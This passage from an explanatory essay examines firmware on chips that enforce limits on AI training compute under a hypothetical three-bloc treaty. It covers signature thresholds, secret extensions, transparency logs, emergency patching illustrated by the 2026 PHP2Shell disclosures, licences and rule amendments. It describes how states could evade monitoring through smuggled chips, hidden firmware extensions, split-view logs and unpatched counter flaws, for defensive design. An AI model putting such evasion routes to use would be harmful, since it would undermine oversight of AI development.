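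Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, cautions that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". For example, suppose the treaty limits a training run to 10^26 FLOP. A host trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then starts a second run of the same size from that model. If the specification counts each run separately, verified firmware will correctly report that both were within the limit. The blocs have to agree on whether this is one run or two before anyone can write the specification.

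## Public logs and secret second versions

A bloc that has checked and signed version 13 can still sign something else. Suppose Bloc C drops its objection to the lower limit, and all three blocs sign version 13. The blocs can also sign an extension, which lets devices keep their current firmware for longer if negotiations over the next version stall. Bloc C secretly obtains an extension for version 12, uses it to keep the old limit and the faulty counter in two of its data centres, and installs version 13 everywhere else.

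Aarne and Petrie point out that a device running on the extension can't detect that an agreed update also exists. The extension's signatures are genuine, and rollback protection doesn't help because the device was never updated past version 12.

### How many blocs have to cheat

Suppose new firmware needs signatures from k of n signers and an extension needs signatures from e of them. Together, the two files carry at least k + e signatures. If every signer signed only one file, there could be at most n signatures, so at least k + e − n signers must have signed both.

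With three blocs and a rule that all three must sign new firmware, the numbers are:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Blocs that must sign both files | Blocs needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

If one signature is enough, Bloc C can cheat alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures, but this makes it easier to hold the system hostage. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two blocs could refuse to extend version 12 and make demands of the third as its chips approached lockdown. Aarne and Petrie add that some people might welcome that leverage if a group used it to win a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules.

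Two versions of new firmware can conflict in the same way. Each needs k of n signatures, so at least 2k − n signers must sign both. Under a 3-of-3 rule, all three signers must sign both versions, so none of them is deceived. Under a 2-of-3 rule, only one has to. Bloc A could send one build to Bloc B and a different build to Bloc C, label both version 13, and sign both. Blocs B and C would each have signed once, and devices would accept either build. A 3-of-5 rule also needs only one double signer, while a 4-of-5 rule needs three.

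If k of n signers must approve each build, any two approving groups share at least 2k − n signers. This overlap must be greater than f to stop f dishonest signers from getting two different versions approved. If those signers might also refuse to sign, the other n − f must be able to reach k without them. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 3f + 1, so tolerating one dishonest signer takes four signers and a threshold of three. With only three blocs signing, a threshold can protect against one bloc's double signing or its refusal to sign, but not both.

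### Attested versions and numbered signatures

Aarne and Petrie also suggest remote attestation, which would reveal any reporting device that still ran version 12. But a host could smuggle some chips to a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit, and those chips would never report.

They also suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor. This signing device would put a serial number or timestamp in everything it signed and keep a record, so that it could refuse to sign two conflicting files. If Bloc C's signature on version 13 were number 41, a secret extension would be number 42. When the next public signature was number 43, the other blocs would ask to see number 42.

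Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research, and some of them look difficult. Bloc C must not have a copy of the key outside the device, so its rivals would need to oversee how the device generates the key. Each bloc needs spare signing devices, which would have to share one record. A gap in the numbers shows only after the next public signature, perhaps months later. An LMS signature already contains the number of its one-time key, but a bloc with full control of its signing module could use key 20,000 for a secret file and leave no visible gap for decades.

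### How a transparency log works

With a transparency log, devices refuse any file that isn't on a public, append-only list. Bloc C would have to put its extension on the list, where Bloc B would see it. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019) explains how people can check such a log without trusting whoever runs it.

The log is a tree that combines hashes in pairs, as LMS does with its one-time keys, until one number, the root, is left. Suppose the log has eight entries, for versions 6 to 13, and uses the toy hash from the measured boot example, the remainder after dividing by 97.

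```
Root                       48
Fours            43                  16
Pairs       60        57        09        86
Entries   11   27   35   49   18   52   74   58
Version    6    7    8    9   10   11   12   13
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For version 13, whose entry hash is 58, the proof consists of its position and the numbers 74, 09 and 43. A device checks it like this:

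1. It joins 74 and 58. The remainder of 7458 is 86.
2. It joins 09 and 86. The remainder of 0986 is 16.
3. It joins 43 and 16. The remainder of 4316 is 48, which matches the root.

The proof grows very slowly as the log gets longer. A log with a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier date. Before version 13, the log had seven entries. Version 12 had no partner, so its hash, 74, moved up a level unchanged. Joining 09 and 74 gave 04, and joining 43 and 04 gave a root of 36. To prove that the eight-entry log extends the old one, the log supplies 74, 58, 09 and 43. Anyone can use 74, 09 and 43 to recompute the old root, and all four to compute the new one. With real hashes, a log that had since altered the entry for version 9 could not feasibly find a set that produces both roots.

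The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which defines these proofs for logs of website certificates, requires a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before they are hashed. This prevents a forger from passing off a hash from higher up the tree as the hash of an entry.

### Witnesses

The log's operator signs a checkpoint, which contains the number of entries and the root. A dishonest operator could create a split view by signing two checkpoints for two different logs. The eighth entry would be version 13 in one log and Bloc C's secret extension in the other, and only Bloc C's devices would receive the extension. Both logs would be consistent with the same first seven entries, so each would pass every check on its own.

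Witnesses are independent servers that make a split view harder. Each one stores the latest checkpoint it has accepted, requires a consistency proof for the next, and then adds its own signature and the time. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, defines each one as a statement that the checkpoint contained the root of the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at that time. A witness that had signed the checkpoint with version 13 would reject the one with the extension. Under a related specification, *tlog witness*, it may also keep the rejected request as possible evidence against the log.

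According to Sigsum, an open-source log project, one witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness. Devices should therefore require signatures from several witnesses, and the arithmetic is the same as for firmware signatures. Three blocs acting as the only witnesses could not handle both a witness that signs two versions and one that refuses to sign. If they added a neutral state as a fourth witness and required any three signatures, one witness could be absent, and a split view would require two dishonest witnesses. Since witnesses don't judge what the entries contain, this would not give the neutral state a vote on firmware.

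### What a device has to check

A device needs the log's public key, the witnesses' public keys and the number of witness signatures to require. These need the same hardware protection as the list of signers, because whoever can change them can switch to a different log. Everything else can arrive with the update. The software package *proof* (2026), for example, puts an entry's position, its inclusion proof and the checkpoint into one record. The device then:

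1. checks the approvers' signatures on the firmware or extension;
2. hashes the file's log entry and uses the inclusion proof to calculate the root;
3. compares the result with the checkpoint;
4. checks the log's signature on the checkpoint and counts the valid witness signatures.

None of these steps needs a network connection, so a technician can bring the update to an isolated data centre on a memory stick. Google has demonstrated this kind of update on a pretend toaster. The toaster stores the proofs beside its firmware and can check them again.

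An offline device can't detect whether the log has grown since the checkpoint, but it can compare the times in the witnesses' signatures with its own clock and reject a checkpoint that is more than a few days old. An inclusion proof shows only that one entry exists, so it would not reveal version 13 to a device with an extension for version 12. But a firmware log is short, since ten years of monthly updates at 100 bytes an entry would take 12 kilobytes. The device could require the full list with every update, recompute the root from it, and reject an extension if the list contained a newer version.

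The witnesses' signatures take more space than the proof. *tlog cosignature* uses Ed25519, which a treaty device should avoid. *tlog witness* recommends ML-DSA-44, so three signatures would take about 7 kilobytes. The blocs might prefer a larger version of ML-DSA.

### Working systems

*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) combined a log with independent rebuilding. A threshold number of developers must sign each release. Some witnesses compile the source code and compare the result with the developers' binary. The witnesses also check that no other release follows the same predecessor, then produce one compact joint signature. Users' computers reject any release without that signature. An honest witness signs at most one of two competing releases. The design requires at least 3f + 1 witnesses to guarantee a single history when f of them are dishonest, the same condition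 as for the blocs.

The researchers tested a prototype on Debian packages. Of 127 packages, 20 produced a different hash from the one Debian had published. In simulated groups of up to 127 witnesses, each witness took about five minutes on average to process a release, mostly spent compiling. The researchers measured compilation on four machines and extrapolated. Approving a snapshot of all 52,000 packages took a witness about 20 seconds of processor time, and users had to download 16% more data than usual. Since the blocs would rebuild version 13 anyway, the log would add little work.

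*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes rebuilding packages after their release rather than before. A slow build then doesn't delay an update, but a bad binary may already be running by the time anybody notices. That risk isn't worth taking for routine treaty updates, which the blocs can prepare months ahead.

The Armored Witness is a small device for running a witness. Its hardware and software are open source, and its builds are reproducible. *armored witness boot* specifies that all its firmware, including the bootloader, must appear in a log. Each log entry records the source code version, compiler version and settings, so outsiders can repeat the build. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 of these devices, but that one team, TrustFabric, operates the network. For a treaty, 15 devices that take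 updates from one team are closer to one witness than to 15 independent ones. An earlier network that used the same team's software watched the logs of Sigsum, Sigstore, Android and LVFS, a service that distributes firmware for Linux computers.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a log for the servers that handle AI requests from Apple devices. Apple logs the measurements of all the code on these servers and promises to publish the software within 90 days. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a logged release can read it. A server with unlogged software could start, but it could not read users' requests.

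Google (2023) describes a similar check for its Oak software. Tinfoil (2025), a company that runs software in protected enclaves, compares each enclave's measurement with an entry in Sigstore's log. A treaty monitor could do the same and reject reports from devices whose firmware wasn't in the log.

These checks still depend on the hardware being genuine. Apple certifies its own servers, with an outside observer present for part of the process. An Ernst & Young audit, included in Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), examined how Apple prepares the servers for use. Rival states would want their own inspectors to do this.

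### Exposing a bad version and blocking it

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the log's operator from the question of whether the entries are safe, and warns that people often forget some of the checks. A log works, Valsorda explains, as long as somebody who can judge the entries eventually reads them. The blocs have a strong reason to read theirs. But if two of three blocs can approve firmware, they can log a version that undercounts and install it while the third watches.

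A log also has no effect on devices that don't check it. The IETF expected web browsers to reject unlogged certificates, giving issuers a strong reason to log them. Its system lets a log issue a signed promise to add a certificate within a fixed time. A treaty device should instead require proof that the firmware has already been logged, since firmware accepted on a promise could run before anyone else saw it.

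The monitor can refuse unlogged files if the agreement only verifies past use, but the device itself has to refuse them if the agreement enforces limits. This also helps with chips that a host has falsely declared lost. They send no reports, but they would still reject a secret extension and lock down when their firmware expired, unless somebody had defeated the enclosure. The check has to be in the first firmware the factory installs, because adding it in a later version does nothing about devices that never install that version.

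## Emergency patches and the time approval takes

Suppose every guarantee processor runs version 13, and Bloc B's engineers find a flaw in it. A network packet with a stated length of zero stops the counter until the device restarts. A host could send itself one such packet and then train a model without using any of its limit. Bloc B writes version 14, which adds one line to reject these packets.

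All three blocs still have to review version 14, because a patch could contain a backdoor. The flaw in version 13 can still be exploited during the review. Bloc B also has to send the others the source code for version 14, and anyone who compares it with version 13 will see the new line and know which packet to send to exploit the flaw. A software company can often keep a flaw secret until its customers have the fix, since most customers aren't attackers, but the treaty's reviewers work for the governments with the most to gain from the flaw.

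Bloc B might even keep the flaw secret and exploit it. A slow approval procedure makes this more tempting, because reporting the flaw would give Bloc B's rivals months to exploit it.

### How an approved fix reaches devices

Voluntary installation is enough for an agreement that only verifies past use, since the monitor can reject reports from version 13 after a deadline. If the agreement enforces limits, a host that wants to use the flaw will keep version 13.

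Firmware that expires, like version 12, eventually forces the host to update. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of perhaps one month for the first versions, so that engineers can quickly patch bugs, and longer lifetimes as the firmware becomes more stable. The end date is inside the signed file, so the blocs can't move it earlier when somebody discovers a flaw.

A licence is a separate signed file that lets a chip run for a limited time. In the offline licensing scheme that Petrie designed for export controls, each licence contains its own number, the identity of one chip and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under eight days. The firmware works like this:

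1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence with its own identity, so that one licence can't serve thousands of chips.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the number permanently and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip stops until it has another valid licence.

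The record in step 3 needs secure memory. A host could copy the contents of ordinary flash memory before using a licence, then restore them and use the licence again. Petrie would prefer to burn fuses, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, three-month licences need about 20 over five years, while weekly licences need 260. Alternatively, the chip can send the regulator a request containing a nonce and wait for a signed reply, so it doesn't need a record of past licences.

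Petrie and Aarne add a minimum firmware version to the licence. Once new licences require version 14, a device running version 13 stops when its current licence expires, and the host has to update it.

The blocs would have to decide how many signatures a licence needs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that one signature from any of several major states could be enough, so that no state could disable another's chips without everyone's agreement. But as with extensions, requiring only one signature lets Bloc C keep its own chips on version 13, while requiring two lets any two blocs shut down the third's chips.

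A host could also save up licences that named version 13. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

### Clocks, counters and isolated sites

A device needs a trustworthy way to tell when its firmware or licence has expired. A real-time clock can keep running while the chip is off, but it needs power, and a host might try to slow it down. A cycle counter needs no power when the chip is idle, because it measures use instead of time. But a host could switch off a thousand chips with most of their allowed cycles left, wait until everybody else had installed version 14, and then run them on version 13. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports to discourage this. A stricter device could have both a clock and a counter, and stop when either reached its limit.

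Petrie also suggests comparing several of the chip's internal clocks. If they show different times, somebody may have tampered with one, and the chip should discard the rest of its allowance.

None of this requires an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data centre could email the regulator a list of chip identities, then carry the licences in on a memory stick. Doing this every week would be a nuisance, so Petrie and Aarne propose a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out. The diode can't carry confirmation to the monitor that version 14 is running, so attestation reports would have to leave by another route, such as a disk that the host's staff inspect first.

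### Adding up the days

Once somebody has found a flaw and started on a repair, the time it remains open is roughly:

exposure = time to write the fix + time to rebuild it + time to sign it + time to install it

Suppose version 14 takes three days to write. Under the ordinary procedure, the blocs take two days to rebuild it and ten to review and sign it. Under an emergency procedure, they take one day to rebuild it and one to review and sign it. The last step depends on the length of the licences.

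| Procedure | Write | Rebuild | Sign | Install | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review, three-month licences | 3 | 2 | 10 | 90 | 105 |
| Emergency review, three-month licences | 3 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 95 |
| Ordinary review, weekly licences | 3 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 22 |
| Emergency review, weekly licences | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 |

The longest possible wait is 90 days, for a device that renewed its licence just before the minimum version changed. If renewals were spread evenly, the average wait would be 45 days, but a host that planned to cheat would try to renew just before the change.

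Rushing the review saves ten days, while replacing three-month licences with weekly ones saves 83. The blocs should therefore shorten the licences before they weaken the review. They would have to do this before an emergency, because a three-month licence already issued remains valid during one.

Whether 105 days would matter depends on what a state could gain in that time. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of the temptation to cheat. Let *W* be the value of winning an AI race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1. Let *d* be the chance that an open race ends in catastrophe, and *p* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

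*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

With their example values of 1.5 for *W* and 0.1 for *d*, the agreement is stable if *p* is below 0.74. Quick detection should keep *p* close to one half. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a firmware flaw might let one side compromise many devices very fast, and *p* would presumably rise the longer the flaw stayed unpatched.

### The PHP patches of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

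The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a flaw for which the longest delay came before anybody had agreed on a fix. A developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024. The security team drafted several repairs, but each had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The work stalled and restarted for months because the team decided by consensus and nobody knew of a working attack. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, and the fix came out 71 days later. The foundation called the original delay "a structural failure", and the team is moving towards majority decisions.

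The three blocs also decide by consensus, so they could stall in the same way over a flaw that looked theoretical and was expensive to fix.

Nearly 100 vendors were preparing for a joint release on 22 October, but on 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that copies spread after the firm deleted it. The foundation brought the release forward by only one day because distributors were still packaging the fix. Then Chainguard, one of the vendors, published its own fixed builds about six hours early. The foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix in binary form while other users waited.

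*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that other vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild and that the disclosure guidelines allowed early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board, replied that people had only been probing. Barnes agrees with Adermann and argues that probing can't be a reason to end an embargo, because it always happens.

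Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). This is some evidence that outsiders knew of the flaws early, though an attempt is not a successful break-in. A treaty that let two blocs skip the full review when a flaw was "under attack" would need to define an attack in advance, or they could declare an emergency over a failed attempt.

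Installation was slow too. Operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports mass activity by attackers shortly after the release. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Even so, *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reported on 30 October that there had been no initial wave of mass hacks. Whittaker attributes this to the vendors largely keeping the secret and to the flaws being difficult to exploit.

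A treaty would avoid some of these problems, because it could keep a register of devices, and licences would stop any device that nobody updated. But the PHP maintainers could share the fix early with vendors who had little reason to attack one another's customers, and the blocs have no such group.

### Emergency procedures and their abuse

The blocs could adopt special rules for urgent repairs, but a bloc could abuse any of them.

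| Procedure | What it allows | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for narrow changes | Two of the three blocs can approve a small repair | Two blocs hide a backdoor in the repair and install it in the third's data centres |
| Automatic expiry | Two blocs' repair runs for 14 days, then lapses unless all three ratify it | The repair steals a key on the first day, or the two blocs reissue it every fortnight |
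| Power to suspend | Two blocs can pause devices but can't change their code | Two blocs pause the third's devices at a crucial moment |
| Staged release | A few devices get the repair first, in case it is faulty | A bloc arranges for its own devices to come last and uses the flaw in the meantime |
| Pre-agreed fallback | Devices switch to restrictive rules that all three blocs approved earlier | A bloc exaggerates a flaw to slow down its rivals |

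A lower signing threshold for narrow patches needs a definition of "narrow". Defining it by limits on what the new code can access would be safer than counting changed lines, since a single line can turn off the counter for jobs with a certain label. For example, two blocs might be allowed to replace a counting module that has no access to the keys, the log or the list of signers, while any change to the core would still need all three blocs.

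Automatic expiry leaves open what a device should run after the repair lapses. It can't return to version 13, because rollback protection forbids it and that version still has the flaw. It would have to lock down or switch to the fallback, so Bloc C could force everyone's devices to do one or the other by refusing to ratify a good repair.

A fallback works only if it doesn't have the same flaw as the version it replaces. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the blocs promise never to revoke a fallback, they can't patch it without the users' cooperation. Version 13 and the fallback should therefore use different code to read network packets, because a flaw in shared code could make both fail.

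A power to suspend devices does the least harm if misused, because no unapproved code enters anyone's data centre. On 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline rather than leave them exposed. For treaty devices, a suspension should cover every bloc, including those that asked for it, and end automatically after a week or two. The suspension would still favour a bloc with secret chips that the order didn't reach. A host could also ignore an order to stop, so the dependable way to suspend a device is to refuse its next licence, which takes up to seven days if licences are weekly.

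Blockchain networks face a similar choice, because a flaw in their code can let a thief take users' money within minutes. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, adopted a constitution in 2023 that gave emergency powers to an elected Security Council. Any nine of its 12 members could together change the network's code immediately, but they had to publish an explanation afterwards. Ordinary changes needed a vote followed by waiting periods, which gave users who objected time to withdraw their funds.

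Nine of 12 is a high threshold, so the council's speed comes mainly from skipping the vote and the waiting periods. The blocs could also speed up approval by keeping reviewers and signers on call, without reducing the number of signatures. The comparison is limited because the council's members all want the network to survive, while Bloc C may prefer to leave a flaw unpatched.

The best combination for an enforcement treaty is probably to issue weekly licences, let two of the three blocs suspend devices or switch them to the fallback, and require all three to approve new code. An agreement that only verifies past use needs less, because a host can install an urgent repair itself and explain the unknown measurement to the monitor.

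### AI models that find flaws

AI models have made flaws much easier to find. The flaw behind the PHP2Shell attack had been in PHP for more than a decade. Calif began an AI-assisted audit at the end of July 2026 and reported the attack less than two weeks later. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause on the same day, and the security company Wiz followed on 24 August. Lorenc says one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the flaw using its own tools and a frontier AI model with a basic prompt.

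This makes a long, secret review hard to defend. If a competent company can find a flaw overnight from a vague warning, then a request for an emergency review is also a useful hint. Bloc C could start using a model to search version 13 for the flaw as soon as Bloc B asked for a meeting, before seeing any of version 14's code.

The number of reports also strains reviewers. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helped sort them, but a person made every decision. A bloc that wanted to delay a repair could overwhelm its rivals' reviewers with plausible reports.

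One repair may not be enough. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another flaw five days after the release, which did not get an emergency patch. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a further flaw that reopened the same route. If the blocs had to use an emergency procedure every few weeks, its lower threshold would in practice become the normal one. To prevent this, they could limit how often two blocs may use the procedure before all three have to agree again.

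An exposure of 105 days therefore looks untenable. Twenty-two days may be acceptable if devices can switch to a sound fallback in the meantime, and the blocs could then keep their full ten-day review. Treaty firmware also has advantages over PHP, because it can be far smaller, engineers can prove parts of it correct, and it has no third-party extensions to break. Each bloc can also check a new version with its own AI models before signing it, which keeps any flaws they find from reaching devices.

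The estimate of three days to write a fix could easily be too optimistic, though. If version 14 took as long to prepare and sign as the PHP fix, the exposure would last 78 days even with weekly licences. The blocs would need a fallback they could accept for that long.

### Reports signed before the fix

Suppose version 13 had been running for 60 days before Bloc B discovered the flaw, and the last devices updated 105 days later. The monitor would then have up to 165 days of reports from devices whose counters a host could have stopped, and that is long enough for a large training run.

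How much the monitor can recover depends on what the flaw affected. If the counter was wrong but the device kept an accurate log of the underlying activity, version 14 can recount from the old log. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest using updated workload classifiers to check old logs for violations that earlier versions missed. They want devices to have enough memory for months of logs. The logs can stay in the host's building, so a recount need not reveal the host's secrets. The prospect of a recount also discourages cheating, since a host can't know what a later version will be able to detect.

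If the flaw let the host alter the log, a recount would be useless. The monitor would have to rely on evidence from outside the device, such as power records, network taps and staff interviews.

A flaw that exposed the device's private key would be worse, because the host could forge reports with any date. It could not change reports the monitor had already received. A monitor should therefore collect reports every day or week and keep its own record of when each one arrived.

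In Bloc B's case, the log might include the stated length of every packet, and version 14 could then search the log for zeros. If a host's log was complete and contained no zeros, the host would have good evidence that it never used the flaw. A host with three weeks missing from its log would have to explain the gap some other way.

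## Amending rules that devices enforce

Rival blocs can agree on what a repair should do even when they disagree about how to approve it, but they may not agree on what a rule change should do. Version 13 originally both fixed the counter and lowered the limit on training runs, say from 10^26 FLOP to 3 × 10^25. Suppose Blocs A and B have signed it, Bloc C refuses because of the lower limit, and version 12 expires in three months.

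### The basic configuration

Aarne and Petrie propose a simple starting arrangement:

- Every approver must sign each new version, including any change to the rules.
- Each version lasts a limited time, for example three months.
- Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version.

Unanimity keeps any group from writing a rule that serves only its own political ends. The firmware's limited lifetime stops an owner from avoiding a new rule by never installing it. Together, however, they could allow a single refusal to leave every device in the world without valid firmware, which the extension is meant to prevent.

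Under this arrangement, Blocs A and B can't impose version 13. When version 12 is about to expire, any two blocs can extend it, which keeps everyone's chips working with the old limit and the faulty counter. Bloc A could offer the counter repair in a separate file, which Bloc C would find hard to refuse in public, but the lower limit would still be in dispute.

### Unanimity or a majority

Suppose the lowest limit Bloc A would accept is 10^25 FLOP, Bloc B's is 3 × 10^25, and Bloc C's is 8 × 10^25. If all three must sign, the limit can't fall below 8 × 10^25. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant approver determines how much risk the whole system accepts. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody who objects. If each approver has an independent 80% chance of supporting a new rule, three approvers will all support it 51% of the time, and ten will all support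 it 11% of the time.

(Once the limit is low, unanimity favours caution instead, since any one approver can refuse to raise it.)

A 2-of-3 rule would let Blocs A and B adopt the limit of 3 × 10^25 that they want, but it would also let them combine against Bloc C on anything else. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state, perhaps to force a leading developer to share its technology. Such a rule can look neutral. For example, a lower limit for everybody hurts Bloc C most if its developers need larger training runs than their rivals to get the same results.

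States could also have different numbers of votes. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1, as with signatures, which is one more than Aarne and Petrie say. Suppose Bloc A has four of ten votes, Blocs B and C have three each, and a change needs seven. Bloc C has *n* − *k* = 3 votes, but Blocs A and B have the other seven and can pass version 13 without it. Raising the requirement to eight would give all three blocs a veto.

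Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto in practice, regardless of how the treaty describes the voting. But they see a case for majority voting, because it would let a group of states restrain one that was becoming too powerful. A government might agree to this if it couldn't tell whether it would later be in the majority or the minority.

### Who counts as an approver

The approvers would probably be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states would have little reason to join a system that gave them no say. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these smaller states could act as one approver. Twenty of them might share a fourth key and sign whenever at least 14 agreed. Under unanimity, version 13 would then need this group's signature as well as Bloc C's. Each member would have only a small part in the decision, and as many as six could be outvoted and still have to run the new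 rules.

Large companies might also have enough leverage to negotiate their own votes. A state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but Aarne and Petrie point out that its government would have an incentive to make them all vote the same way.

### Extensions and deadlock

The number of signatures needed for an extension determines who gains from a stalemate.

| Signatures needed to extend version 12 | Bloc C's position if it rejects the lower limit |
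|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | It can keep version 12 running by itself and has little reason to compromise |
| 2 of 3 | It needs one other bloc. If A and B both refuse, all devices lock down, including their own |
| 3 of 3 | It can lock down all devices, and so can either of the others |

A one-signature rule also permits the secret extensions that a public log is meant to expose, while a higher threshold makes hostage-taking easier.

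The strength of a threat to withhold a signature depends on what each bloc would lose in a lockdown. If Bloc A owns 60% of the chips and Bloc C owns 15%, Bloc A would lose four times as much computing power as Bloc C. Bloc C could hold out longer, even though it has the smallest AI industry. A bloc that had secretly bypassed the firmware on its own chips would lose nothing, and could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

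Even when all the blocs act in good faith, extensions favor any bloc that prefers the current rules, because it can keep asking for another three months. Shorter extensions, of perhaps 30 days, would bring the blocs back to the negotiations sooner but would also create more deadlines to exploit.

Advanced AI could affect everyone's survival, as Aarne and Petrie observe, so some people might welcome the veto and argue that development should proceed only with the consent of all the major powers. The veto would be easier to accept if the blocs separated research chips from those that run finished models, because a deadlock would then stop new training runs while hospitals and banks kept their AI services. But the veto would help a bloc that wanted to halt AI development much more than it would help Bloc C, which is refusing version 13 because it wants to train larger models.

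### A baseline that nobody can revoke

Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline ruleset to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee owners some forms of computation whatever the approvers decided. They describe two kinds of permission. A device could allow any computation if it confirmed that it was in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world. It could also allow specific jobs that some authority had signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards.

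With a generous baseline, the blocs might not need extensions, because ordinary services would continue after version 12 expired while the negotiators kept talking. A 2-of-3 rule would also be less threatening, since Bloc C could decline version 13 and accept the baseline instead. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the baseline would satisfy a major state for long, because it would shut that state out of frontier research indefinitely.

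The baseline is hard to set. Petrie and Aarne note that it would undermine the limits if it allowed too much, and would be almost the same as having no baseline if it allowed too little.

Flaws in the baseline are a worse problem, because a fallback that nobody can revoke is also hard to patch. Suppose the baseline permits clusters of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, the most that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would leave unmonitored. Such a cluster would take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP of training, by the draft's estimate. If somebody later found an efficient way to train one model across many clusters with slow connections, a thousand clusters could do the same amount of training in about 18 hours. Everybody would know about the loophole, but the blocs would need the owners' cooperation to close it.

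Irrevocably approving a specific model carries a similar risk, because people may not discover how dangerous the model is until long after its release. Petrie and colleagues also warn that states could undermine the common rules if each could approve jobs for itself. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline very hard to build into early devices, so the first treaty to use such devices would probably have to rely on extensions.

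### Limits on future rules, and ratchets

Bloc C might accept majority voting if the firmware restricted what a majority could do. A numerical restriction is easy to write. For example, unchangeable code in the device could reject any update that set the training limit below 10^25 FLOP. But better algorithms might one day make smaller runs dangerous, and nobody could then lower the limit to cover them.

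A restriction based on fairness would be more useful, but Aarne and Petrie don't know how to express one in code. Although a device can compare two numbers, it can't determine whether a rule puts a particular state at a disadvantage. For version 13, that depends on how efficiently Bloc C's developers train their models.

A ratchet is a simpler restriction that only lets rules become more permissive. The blocs could create one just by making updates voluntary, since owners would then install only versions that gave them more freedom. Owners would not have to fear that a later update would make their devices report to a foreign government.

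Under a ratchet, Blocs A and B could never force the lower limit or the repair on Bloc C. The repair is a stricter rule from the owner's point of view because the corrected counter records operations that version 12 missed. Aarne and Petrie recognise that voluntary updates leave security flaws unpatched, and the flaws that owners most want to keep are the ones that weaken the limits.

A ratchet makes more sense if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious AI incident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves them unsure how far it extends. New devices would block every large computation except those on an approved list, and later updates would only add to the list. The first devices would go to data centres that run approved models. Research would pause, then gradually move to the new chips as the rules loosened. Better algorithms are a problem here too,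 because they could make computations below the original limit dangerous.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a way to avoid shared rulemaking. With a binding commitment, an owner places its own devices under a rule for a fixed period and can't remove the rule early. Bloc A could commit a tenth of its chips to the lower limit for six months, wait for Blocs B and C to do the same, and then commit another tenth. If Bloc C did nothing, Bloc A would have only a tenth of its chips under the lower limit. Each bloc would renew its commitments well before they ended, so a failure to renew would give the others some warning.

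### How states amend treaties

Governments have long had to update technical rules without renegotiating whole treaties. Under Article 40 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind an existing party that hasn't accepted it. If Bloc C rejected a lower limit, Blocs A and B could still adopt it between themselves, but the old treaty would govern their relations with Bloc C.

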